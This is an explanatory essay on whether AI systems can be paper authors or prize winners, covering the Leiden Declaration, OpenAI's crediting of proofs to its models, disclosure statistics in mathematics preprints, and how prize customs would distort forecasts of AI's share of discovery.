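In February 2026, four theoretical physicists who had used ChatGPT 5.2 extensively added Kevin Weil of OpenAI as an author "on behalf of" the model, according to Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett in *What does generative AI mean for science?*. This was a compromise that represented the AI in the author list while giving journals a human to deal with.

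Fortnow would name a company as the author when it runs an unreleased model. The model becomes a tool once the company releases it, and an outsider who then uses it to solve a problem with a single prompt is the sole author, provided the paper discloses what the model did. This rule is workable for editors, but it makes authorship depend on who had access to the model, even if the model's contribution was identical.

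The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite position to OpenAI on credit. A 16-person working group published it on 2 June, after a conference in Leiden the previous September. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people had signed by 19 June. Under the heading "Affirm the humanity of authorship", it reserves both credit and responsibility for people. It asks authors to add a section on the tools and computing resources they used, including proof assistants and language models. Because AI often fails to cite the work it draws on, it also asks authors to search for those sources themselves and to say so in the paper if they cannot trace them.

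OpenAI's position and the declaration both make people responsible for an AI's proof, but they differ on whether those people should also get the credit.

### The argument from accountability

The main argument against AI authorship has three premises.

1. Every author of a paper must be able to answer for it.
2. To answer for a paper, an author must be someone whom others can hold responsible.
3. Nobody can hold an AI responsible.

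Pennock (2026) argues in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that an AI cannot be an author, even if it can do research independently. The argument depends on moral responsibility, not the quality of the research, so if it is sound, better agents would not change the conclusion. Pennock also objects to calling such systems "scientists", a word that King and Kitano use freely. The people who run the agents have to oversee them, disclose accurately what the agents contributed, and respond when other scientists or the public raise concerns.

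#### Can an AI be responsible?

COPE's legal reason for the third premise is weaker than its ethical one. Legislators could change what counts as a legal entity, and a company already is one. OpenAI can own copyright, sign a licence and declare a conflict of interest, so the legal reason does not exclude a paper signed "OpenAI". The ACM's ban on collective authors excludes such a paper.

The ethical reason is harder to overcome. A reader of Harris's blog argued that holding someone accountable is pointless unless it can make a difference to them, and that it makes no difference to software running on a server. A company could withdraw a model that fabricated a result, but the company would bear the loss. A future AI that could care about its reputation would be a different kind of system, and the premise would have to be reconsidered for it.

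#### The test of large teams

The premise that every author must answer for the paper is hard to apply to large human teams. No member of a 3,000-person collaboration can personally vouch for the detector, the software and the statistics. Read literally, the ACM and arXiv rules would leave such a paper with almost no authors. The ICMJE's wording is easier to satisfy, because an engineer asked about the statistics can make sure that a colleague answers. The ACM also allows an author who died before publication, and so cannot answer for the paper, to stay on it with the family's or estate's permission.

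One could weaken the premise to require only that each part of the paper have at least one author who can answer for it. Physics papers meet this requirement. So would a paper by a mathematician and an AI if the mathematician accepted responsibility for everything, though a paper by Claude alone would not. Another reader of Harris's blog drew this conclusion about joint papers and wanted the ACM to allow AI co-authors on those terms.

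A better repair is to require each author to answer for their own part. The detector engineer can do that, and would lose a career for faking the data. The dead author could have done it while the work was going on. An AI still cannot, so it would be the only listed author not accountable for any part of the work. This version of the premise fits how large collaborations work and keeps the conclusion, so large teams do not refute the argument. They do show that the ACM and arXiv demand more of human authors than many can deliver.

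#### Can people answer for an AI's work?

If AI systems are not authors, people have to answer for the AI's work, and they may not be able to. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, gave groups of coding agents a short description of a topic or field, access to papers and computing tools, and an instruction to make real progress without stopping, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had written research notes, paper-length drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but estimated that checking everything would take them months.

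Journals assume that an author has checked a paper before reviewers do. Someone who signed all of an AI system's output today would accept the blame for any mistakes without knowing whether there were any. The accountability argument would still identify the right kind of author, but readers would gain much less from the signature, because it would no longer be evidence that a person had understood the work.

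In mathematics, a proof assistant can do most of the checking for correctness. It cannot check citations, and some of the complaints have been about them. Two days after OpenAI's August release, Miller (2026) criticised the company's citations in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* and described trying to raise the problem with the company. In its statement, OpenAI accepted responsibility for the correctness of the proofs. The Leiden Declaration makes human authors responsible for the completeness and accuracy of the citations as well.

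### Authorship as a record of the work

OpenAI's defence treats the author line as a factual statement of who produced the result. On that view, a rule against AI authors makes some papers misleading. Harris reports that several mathematicians declined to sign the Leiden Declaration because they thought an AI that generates a valid proof should sometimes be listed as its author.

Fortnow describes a case in which two people contribute equally to a paper by email, and then one discovers that the other, a student, has mostly been pasting the emails into ChatGPT and sending back its replies. The student should come off the paper, but Fortnow finds it strange to call the remaining person the sole author, since half the ideas came from somewhere else.

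Harris, a member of the group that wrote the declaration, replies that there is no neutral definition of "author" by which to judge whether the record is correct. Silicon Reckoner cites the philosopher Michel Foucault, who thought that in mathematics an author's name had become little more than a label for theorems. In Harris's view, societies decide whom to call an author according to whom they want to reward and hold to account, and the declaration is an openly political decision of this kind. This rebuts the claim that logic requires AI authorship, but not the complaint that a political decision can leave readers with a false idea of how a proof came about.

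The critics also question OpenAI's motives. Naming a model as the source of a proof advertises the model. One of the declaration's authors told Harris that taking all the responsibility and none of the credit was a clever political move, and a reader of Fortnow's post called the omission of human names deceptive marketing ahead of a share sale. OpenAI does have a commercial interest, but that has no bearing on whether the model produced the proof.

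In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford thinks the goal should be to expand public mathematical knowledge, whether people, AI or both together make the discoveries, while preserving people's ability to understand them. Readers who share that goal still need to know where a proof came from, if only to judge how carefully to check it.

The best reply to OpenAI is that a paper can reserve its author line for the people who take responsibility for it, as the Leiden Declaration asks, and record the AI's work in a disclosure statement. The two quantum cryptography papers did this, so their readers won't be misled. But the strength of this reply depends on the quality of the disclosures.

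### Can journals enforce the rules?

An editor can enforce a ban on AI authors by reading the names, but a rule that people must have made a real contribution is much harder to enforce because the editor cannot see who did what. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) notes that an entirely AI-generated manuscript has already received review scores high enough for acceptance at a machine-learning workshop. Software that claims to detect AI writing doesn't solve the problem. Harris ran OpenAI's August statement through one such program, which classified the sentence about attribution as AI-written, but he takes no position on the program's reliability and would not use it to reject a student's essay. Even a perfect detector would show only who wrote the text, and a person can write up a proof that an AI found.

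Disclosing AI use can also count against authors. Castellacci and colleagues cite research by BaHammam in which readers rated manuscripts 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale when they knew AI had helped, and only 1.5% of medical manuscripts disclosed the use of language models. Castellacci and colleagues conclude that voluntary norms will fail and that hiring and promotion committees need disclosure to be mandatory, standardised and verifiable. Otherwise, a committee reading a candidate's papers cannot tell how good the candidate would be without the AI, or with a different one.

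*Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) proposes a rule for assigning credit without knowing who did the work. An evaluator would subtract every part of a paper that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand, and credit the author with what is left, such as choosing the problem or making the decisive observation. The evaluator could then rely on tests of AI ability that anyone can run, instead of accounts of the work that no outsider can verify.

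The drawback is that credit would depend on the date. A lemma that no standard tool could prove in January might be routine by December, so the same paper would count for less with a hiring committee at the end of the year than at the start. The test would also require a model that had not read the paper. A mathematician who spent a year on an argument without using AI could receive no credit for it.

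Supporters of disclosure rules can reply that journals cannot check for invented data before publication either, yet they forbid it and retract papers when somebody exposes it. A clear rule makes silence about AI use misconduct rather than a matter of taste, which matters most to authors with careers to protect. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants mathematics journals and conferences to require detailed statements and authors to treat them as part of the research. He opens the essay with his own disclosure, which lists what GPT-5.6 Sol did, including finding examples, searching for legal precedents and helping with the bibliography, and states that all of the writing is human.

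Polite requests also seem to have some effect. De Bie wrote to the authors behind each of 152 mathematics papers, posted to arXiv between 14 and 18 September 2026 in classical analysis and representation theory, about the paper's AI statement. There were 33 replies, and several authors promised to add a statement to their next version. Some refused to name the model they had used. Guo would support them, and prefers statements that describe what the tools did without advertising a product. De Bie wants authors to name the model, the theorem or section it worked on, and whether it was exploring, proving or reviewing. Anyone comparing models or tracking their progress will need the details De Bie asks for.

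### What the rules do to the data

Methods that divide credit among co-authors start from the names on the paper, so authorship rules determine what those methods can detect. Ragavan's paper attributes its core ideas to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, but Shen and Barabási's method gives Ragavan 100% of the credit as the only listed author. The table compares what a researcher would learn from the author line under each current practice.

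| Names on the paper | Example | What the author line records | What a disclosure has to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | The two quantum cryptography papers | No contribution from AI | Which ideas came from the model |
| A company | OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's conjecture | One author that combines the model and the staff | The model, and the people who prompted it and checked the proof |
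| A model | Anthropic's disproof of the same conjecture | An AI author, if the database can recognise one | The version, and the people who directed it |

Counting AI authors would therefore credit Anthropic's models with discoveries and OpenAI's with none, only because the companies sign papers differently. Papers by mixed teams would be no easier to interpret. Will Sawin of Princeton improved OpenAI's result on repeated distances soon after its release, and Fortnow noted that mathematicians often merge such papers. If a merged paper were signed "Sawin and OpenAI", equal division would give Sawin half of the credit and leave the other half to the company and its model together.

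If authors follow the rules, author data will list no AI, and disclosure statements will be the only public source of information about its use. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* found that the share of mathematics papers on arXiv that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. In De Bie's mid-September sample, which covers only two areas of mathematics, the share was about 40%.

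The rise in disclosure is not the same as a rise in use. If U is the share of papers whose authors used AI, and h is the share of those authors who disclose it, then the share of papers with a disclosure is

D = U × h

If, for illustration, a fifth of AI users disclosed their use in April and half did in August, use would have risen two and a half times, from 20% of papers to 50%, while disclosure rose sixfold. The share of users who disclose, h, has probably kept rising since the Navier–Stokes announcement in September, as publishers have tightened their rules and colleagues have written to authors.

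De Bie's sample shows how wide the uncertainty is.

| AI statement | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 55.9% |
| No AI used | 6 | 3.9% |
| AI used only for other tasks, such as language or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
| AI used for the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |

If every statement is true, the share of papers that used AI for the mathematics is between 35%, if none of the authors who said nothing about AI use used it, and 91%, if all of them did. If half of them did, a rule requiring truthful statements in every journal would raise the recorded share from 35% to 63% without any change in how mathematicians worked. A forecaster who did not know about the rule would report a sudden acceleration in AI use. Springer's deadline at the end of 2026 is likely to cause a smaller jump in the share recorded for journal papers, and arXiv papers may follow as authors prepare them for submission.

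Estimates depend just as much on how a study defines AI use. Abrishami found that 6% of the August papers credited AI with a substantial research contribution, about a quarter of those that acknowledged AI. In De Bie's sample, 53 of the 61 papers that disclosed AI use, or 87%, had used it for the mathematics. The samples cover different months and fields, but most of the gap between a quarter and 87% probably comes from the categories, since checking a lemma with AI is a mathematical use but not a substantial contribution. Neither figure measures AI's share of the credit or the importance of the papers. To learn how much AI contributed to major discoveries, a researcher would have to read the disclosure statements for the few results that specialists consider important.

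Journals could make the statements far more useful by using a fixed form, with a required answer for each stage of the work and the same categories every year. They could also estimate h directly by choosing a random sample of accepted papers, asking the authors for their logs in confidence, and comparing the logs with the statements. If 60% of authors who used AI for the mathematics disclosed it, a recorded share of 35% would imply a true share of about 58%. Deleted logs would make the estimate unreliable, so journals would have to ask all authors to keep their logs from the start.

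## How prizes may change

Journals can list only people as authors and describe the AI's work in a disclosure statement. A prize committee has room for only a few names and a short citation, so it has to choose whom to credit. If an AI did much of the work, the committee could honour the people who posed the problem and checked the answer, the people who built the system, the organisation that ran it, or the AI itself. It could also refuse to honour the result. The best choice depends on what the committee wants its prize to achieve.

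### What prizes are for

Prizes motivate people to attempt hard things, help outsiders decide whom to trust, hire or fund, and honour people who deserve thanks. One medal usually serves all three purposes for a human scientist, so committees have rarely had to separate them.

A prize can't motivate today's AI systems, which work on whatever their operators assign, but it can motivate the companies that make them, though hardly through money. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the company spent millions of dollars on computing for its proof, more than the $1 million prize. OpenAI is not claiming the money, but its agents worked on every open Millennium problem, so the prize list still influenced what the company worked on, through the fame of the problems on it.

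A medal would also be a poor guide to an AI's abilities. A university can learn something lasting about a scientist from a Nobel Prize, but companies replace their models every few months. Buyers would learn more from a test of the current version that counted its failures. The medal would be an advertisement for the company. A human winner's medal, like a list of papers, would also become weaker evidence of what that person could do without AI.

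A committee that honoured an AI would have to believe that the AI deserved thanks, not just that its output was valuable. Astronomers value a good telescope without thanking it. The people who built the AI can deserve thanks, and so can anyone who used it well.

Prizes can also free their winners to do less fashionable work. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, spent about half his working time for roughly five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) quotes him as saying that medallists feel freer to do such things, and regrets that anyone should need a medal for that. A prize for an AI's discovery would not have this effect, because an AI company does not need this freedom and a model could not use it.

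### The Fields Medal winners' declaration

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields Medal winners issued a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They included Terence Tao, Peter Scholze and Yu Deng, who had won the medal that July. The declaration argues that AI companies harm mathematics by treating its problems as a benchmark, and that their goals are "severely misaligned" with those of mathematicians.

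The medallists' central claim is that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, solving a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the solution until it could go into a textbook. Prize committees could therefore reward new ideas by rewarding solutions, which are much easier to judge. AI can now produce solutions without that long process of discussion and simplification. They also complained that companies rush to announce results, leaving no time to write them up properly or cite earlier work.

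The declaration proposes no change to prizes, but its argument applies to them. If a solution no longer implies understanding, a prize for the first solution rewards the wrong thing.

Gowers agreed that mathematics faces a crisis but declined to sign. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026), he argues that mathematicians lie along a spectrum. Some want mainly to understand and treat problems as a means to that end, while others want mainly to solve problems and treat understanding as the means. Gowers thinks mathematics has benefited from having both, and did not want to tell many colleagues, or himself, that their temperament was wrong. (He has had early and free access to OpenAI's models but says the company has never paid him.)

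This is a good reply to the claim that understanding is the primary goal of all mathematics. It is a weaker defense of prizes for solutions, because people who love solving problems want to solve them themselves and gain little when someone receives a prize for a machine's solution.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than results but objects that mathematicians built the institutions that reward results, including departments that count papers and journals that compete for theorems. Doğan thinks that 25 Fields medallists wasted a chance to push for different rewards.

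In the other response on the same page, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind expects prizes for being first to solve a "difficult" problem to become pointless. Finding longitude at sea once attracted great effort and large rewards, but satellites now do it for everyone. Nguyen thinks mathematicians should look for new problems if the famous ones turn out to be easy for machines.

Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, has proposed a change that would meet Doğan's complaint. He wants universities to give credit for "motivated explanations", which show how somebody could have thought of an idea. A motivated explanation introduces a new concept only after the problem it solves is clear, whereas a proof may begin with a definition that seems to come from nowhere. The author may also start with a plausible idea that fails. Sanderson admits that no computer program will ever verify such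 work the way Lean verifies proofs. A committee that rewarded explanations would judge their quality much as a literary jury does, and its decisions would be easier to dispute.

Karl Deisseroth, one of the 2026 medicine laureates, is more hopeful than the declaration about answers that scientists get before they understand them. He told AFP that once scientists know something is understandable, they can take time to understand it. He added that he understands things by writing about them in his own words.

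### The Clay Mathematics Institute's position

The Clay Mathematics Institute faces the question first because AI has now settled two of its problems. To award a prize, its rules require that a suitable outlet has published the solution, that two years have passed since publication, and that mathematicians worldwide generally accept it. The institute decides at its sole discretion whether a solution meets these conditions, and it owes no explanation to the people whose work it evaluates (Clay Mathematics Institute, 2022).

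The Riemann proof makes the third condition ambiguous. Mathematicians can accept that the theorem is true because several programs have checked it, even though nobody understands why it is true. The Clay Mathematics Institute seemed to favour the stricter reading on 4 December, when it linked acceptance to understanding. It conceded that it had written the rules when computers and formal verification were far less developed, but said that the principles behind them were still valid and an unhurried process still valuable.

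In its earlier statement, *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (Clay Mathematics Institute, 2026), the institute said only that the problem had "apparently been settled". It did not explain in either statement who would receive a prize for a proof that an AI had found. OpenAI's refusal to claim the money may not settle the matter, because the institute accepts no direct submissions, so nobody formally applies for the prize.

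The Clay Mathematics Institute may include people in an award for crucial earlier work. On that basis, theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, imagined the Navier–Stokes prize going to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose research programme the result built on. That would be a generous reading of the rule, because including people in an award suggests that somebody else is the main winner. It is unclear whether those who did the earlier work could win the prize alone.

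The institute has made one award so far, the Poincaré prize, which it offered to Grigori Perelman alone and not to the teams that had checked his proof and written out the details. Sharing the Riemann prize with whoever makes the Riemann proof intelligible would be new.

### The options

#### Credit the people who posed the problem and checked the answer

Prizes would change least if committees followed an existing precedent and honoured the person who discovered what an AI's molecule could do. Cristianini notes that systematic screening, which people think of as mechanical, has already led to Nobel Prizes, including those for the malaria drug artemisinin and the antibacterial drug prontosil. The chemists Josef Klarer and Fritz Mietzsch made prontosil, but the 1939 medicine prize went only to Gerhard Domagk, who discovered in tests on mice that it cured infections.

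Stefan Hell, who shared the 2014 chemistry prize, argues that a Nobel-worthy discovery includes recognising that a finding matters and showing how it will change science. The Vikings reached America nearly 500 years before Columbus, he said, but their arrival didn't change the world. His comments appear in Grove (2026), *Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?*, a Times Higher Education article based on interviews at that summer's meeting of laureates in Lindau, Germany. Georg Nagel, one of the 2026 medicine laureates, told AFP that people still have to interpret an AI's answers and check whether they are true.

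Omar Yaghi, who shared the 2025 chemistry prize, expects AI to produce so many results that asking the right question will become harder than finding the answer. He thinks future winners will be those who connect a discovery to society, perhaps with a "room full of bees" doing much of the work. But Craig Mello, a 2006 medicine laureate, told Grove that AI might eventually run entire research programmes without people. Hell's argument holds only while it is people who recognise what matters.

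The human contribution can also be too small to merit a prize. In the Navier–Stokes case, the Clay Institute posed the question and Lean checked the answer, which leaves OpenAI's staff with credit for steering the search. Mukunth (2026), in *Who wins the science prize when AI makes the discovery?*, suggests that people who can verify a proof but not fully reconstruct it are more like curators than co-authors.

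The new AI for Discovery Award, for researchers who use AI responsibly to address social problems, already takes this approach. The Nature Awards and an AI science institute within Boston Consulting Group announced the first award in November 2026. ScienceNet's *首届AI赋能科学发现奖揭晓* (2026) lists the four winners.

| Winner | Institution | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Skinnider | Princeton University | Identifying unknown molecules in the human body |
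| Houriiyah Tegally | Stellenbosch University, South Africa | Combining genetic, disease and climate data to predict outbreaks |
| Kevin Jablonka | Friedrich Schiller University Jena, Germany | Combining experimental results with the scientific literature on chemistry and materials |
| Chai Yang | Hong Kong Polytechnic University | Building sensors that process information with AI inside the device |

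Each winner receives online training from the consultancy's experts and $10,000 for further research, according to ScienceNet. The award therefore seems meant more to motivate researchers than to judge a finished discovery. The category is also broad, since it includes Chai's sensors, where AI is part of the invention but need not have helped to make it.

#### Credit the builders

The Nobel committee honoured the builders of AlphaFold in 2024. Older instruments offer a precedent too, but they suggest that builders may not share in prizes for what others discover with their tools. Ernst Ruska helped to build the first electron microscope in the early 1930s and received half of the 1986 physics prize for it. He had no share in the 1974 medicine prize, which went to Albert Claude, Christian de Duve and George Palade for discoveries about the cell, many of which relied on electron microscopes.

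Mukunth argues that because mathematicians have won Fields Medals for inventing techniques, the inventors of a machine that invents techniques might deserve at least as much recognition. An electron microscope produces images that a biologist must interpret, whereas a language model can supply the interpretation as well.

General models have thousands of builders, and no committee could easily pick three of them for a prize. The same few leaders might also have a claim to the physics, chemistry and medicine prizes in the same year, for discoveries in fields they knew little about. Mukunth adds that the builders themselves depend on the people who wrote the training texts and on poorly paid workers who label data.

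#### Credit an organisation

The Norwegian Nobel Committee gave half of the 2007 peace prize to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which draws on thousands of researchers. The 2025 Breakthrough Prize in Fundamental Physics went to four collaborations at CERN with more than 13,000 members. A committee that followed these examples could honor an organization instead of choosing three people. A prize to OpenAI, for example, would match the company's practice of signing papers under its own name.

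Awarding a prize to an AI system is problematic because a company sells that system, whereas CERN's collaborations don't sell access to the Higgs boson. A prize could also reward conduct that mathematicians dislike. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, theHigherGeometer described a norm under which senior mathematicians leave a problem alone if they hear that somebody's student is working on it. OpenAI did the opposite after the September rumour, and a medal would encourage its competitors to do the same.

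#### Name the AI

Prize committees have few precedents for naming an AI as a winner. The closest may be *Time* magazine's choice of the computer as "Machine of the Year" for 1982, in place of its usual Man of the Year. Cristianini sees legal personhood and the quality of a machine's contributions as obstacles to an AI winning a prize, but thinks both could be overcome.

The main advantage of naming a model as a laureate is accuracy. If the model supplied the essential idea, the public would know. But a committee could credit the model in the citation without making it a laureate. A model cannot collect a medal, spend the money or answer for the work later. Nobel Prizes typically come two or three decades after the discovery, by which time the model's maker would almost certainly have retired it and might no longer exist.

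#### Give no prize for AI-led work

The Fields Medal excludes some great work because winners must be under 40. Andrew Wiles was too old when he completed his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so the International Mathematical Union gave him a special silver plaque in 1998. A committee could similarly keep its main prize for people and recognise AI-led results in another way.

Human-only prizes would still motivate people to attempt hard problems and help universities decide whom to hire. They might also protect variety in research. Walter Gilbert, a 1980 chemistry laureate, told Grove he worried that scientists guided by language models would converge on the same questions, when big discoveries come from unexpected results.

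But committees would find the rule as hard to enforce as journals find theirs, and scientists hoping for a prize would have even more reason to hide what the AI did. The rule also fits some prizes better than others. The Fields Medal recognises mathematicians, but Nobel's will rewards those who confer the greatest benefit on humankind, so it would be strange for a medicine committee to pass over a cure because a machine had found it.

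### How a change of custom would distort the record

Forecasters can rely on lists of winners to estimate AI's share of discovery only if the custom stays the same. Suppose that scientists make 20 prize-worthy discoveries in a decade, AI leads 8 of them, and a committee honours 10 without considering whether AI led them. On average, it will choose 4 led by AI and 6 led by people. Suppose that large collaborations made 2 of those 6.

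| Custom | Winners that a forecaster would attribute to AI | Apparent AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Honour those who posed and checked | None, as all the names are people who used AI | 0% |
| Honour the builders every time | 4 prizes to builders | 40% |
| Honour the builders once, then the users | 1 prize to builders | 10% |
| Honour organisations | 6 prizes, if the forecaster counts every organisation | 60% |
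| Name the AI | 4 prizes to models | 40% |
| Give no prize for AI-led work | None | 0% |

AI leads 40% of the discoveries in every row. If the committee switched from the first custom to naming the AI, AI's apparent share would rise from zero to 40% without any change in the research.

The third row may be the most realistic. The committee honoured AlphaFold's builders in 2024. If it treats AlphaFold as it treated the electron microscope, later prizes for discoveries made with AlphaFold will go to biologists, and a forecaster who looks only at the laureates' names will miss AI's contribution to those discoveries.

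Excluding AI-led work, as in the last row, also distorts the human record. Of the 12 human-led discoveries, 6 (50%) win when AI-led work competes and 10 (83%) win when the committee excludes it. With exclusion, fewer would be left waiting, so the recognition lag for human discoveries would probably shorten. A forecaster might conclude that committees had become quicker, and then wrongly expect AI's discoveries to win sooner too.

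New prizes can also make AI's contribution to science appear to grow. The AI for Discovery Award added four AI-related winners to the record in November 2026, but only because its founders had created an award for using AI and chosen four winners. Even if AI's contribution doubles, the award might still have four winners next year. Prizes for explanation would have the opposite effect, because an award to a mathematician for making an AI's proof intelligible would look like a human success.

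The timing of prizes is also misleading because recognition comes long after the discovery. In his Lindau lecture, Yaghi said that ChatGPT had helped his laboratory make in two weeks a kind of crystal that used to take years. But he doubts that AI will do much to shorten the wait for a Nobel, since proving a discovery's use to society takes time. If a committee began naming AI systems in 2040, the first work it honored might date from the 2020s, so the sudden appearance of AI winners would reveal little about research in 2040.

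Prize committees might not explain their choices. If the Clay Institute never awards the Navier–Stokes prize, its rules allow it to withhold the reason. Outsiders would then have to guess whether it doubted that mathematicians understood the proof, could not decide whom to credit, or objected to the AI.

Forecasters can reduce these errors by recording AI's part in each winning discovery separately from the names of the winners. When the custom for naming winners changes, they can also apply the new custom to past prizes, just as statisticians calculate both the old and new versions of a price index for the same period when they change the goods in it. For example, a panel could estimate how many of the last ten prizes would have named an AI under the new custom. If the answer is three, and four of the next ten prizes name an AI, the increase is one, not four.
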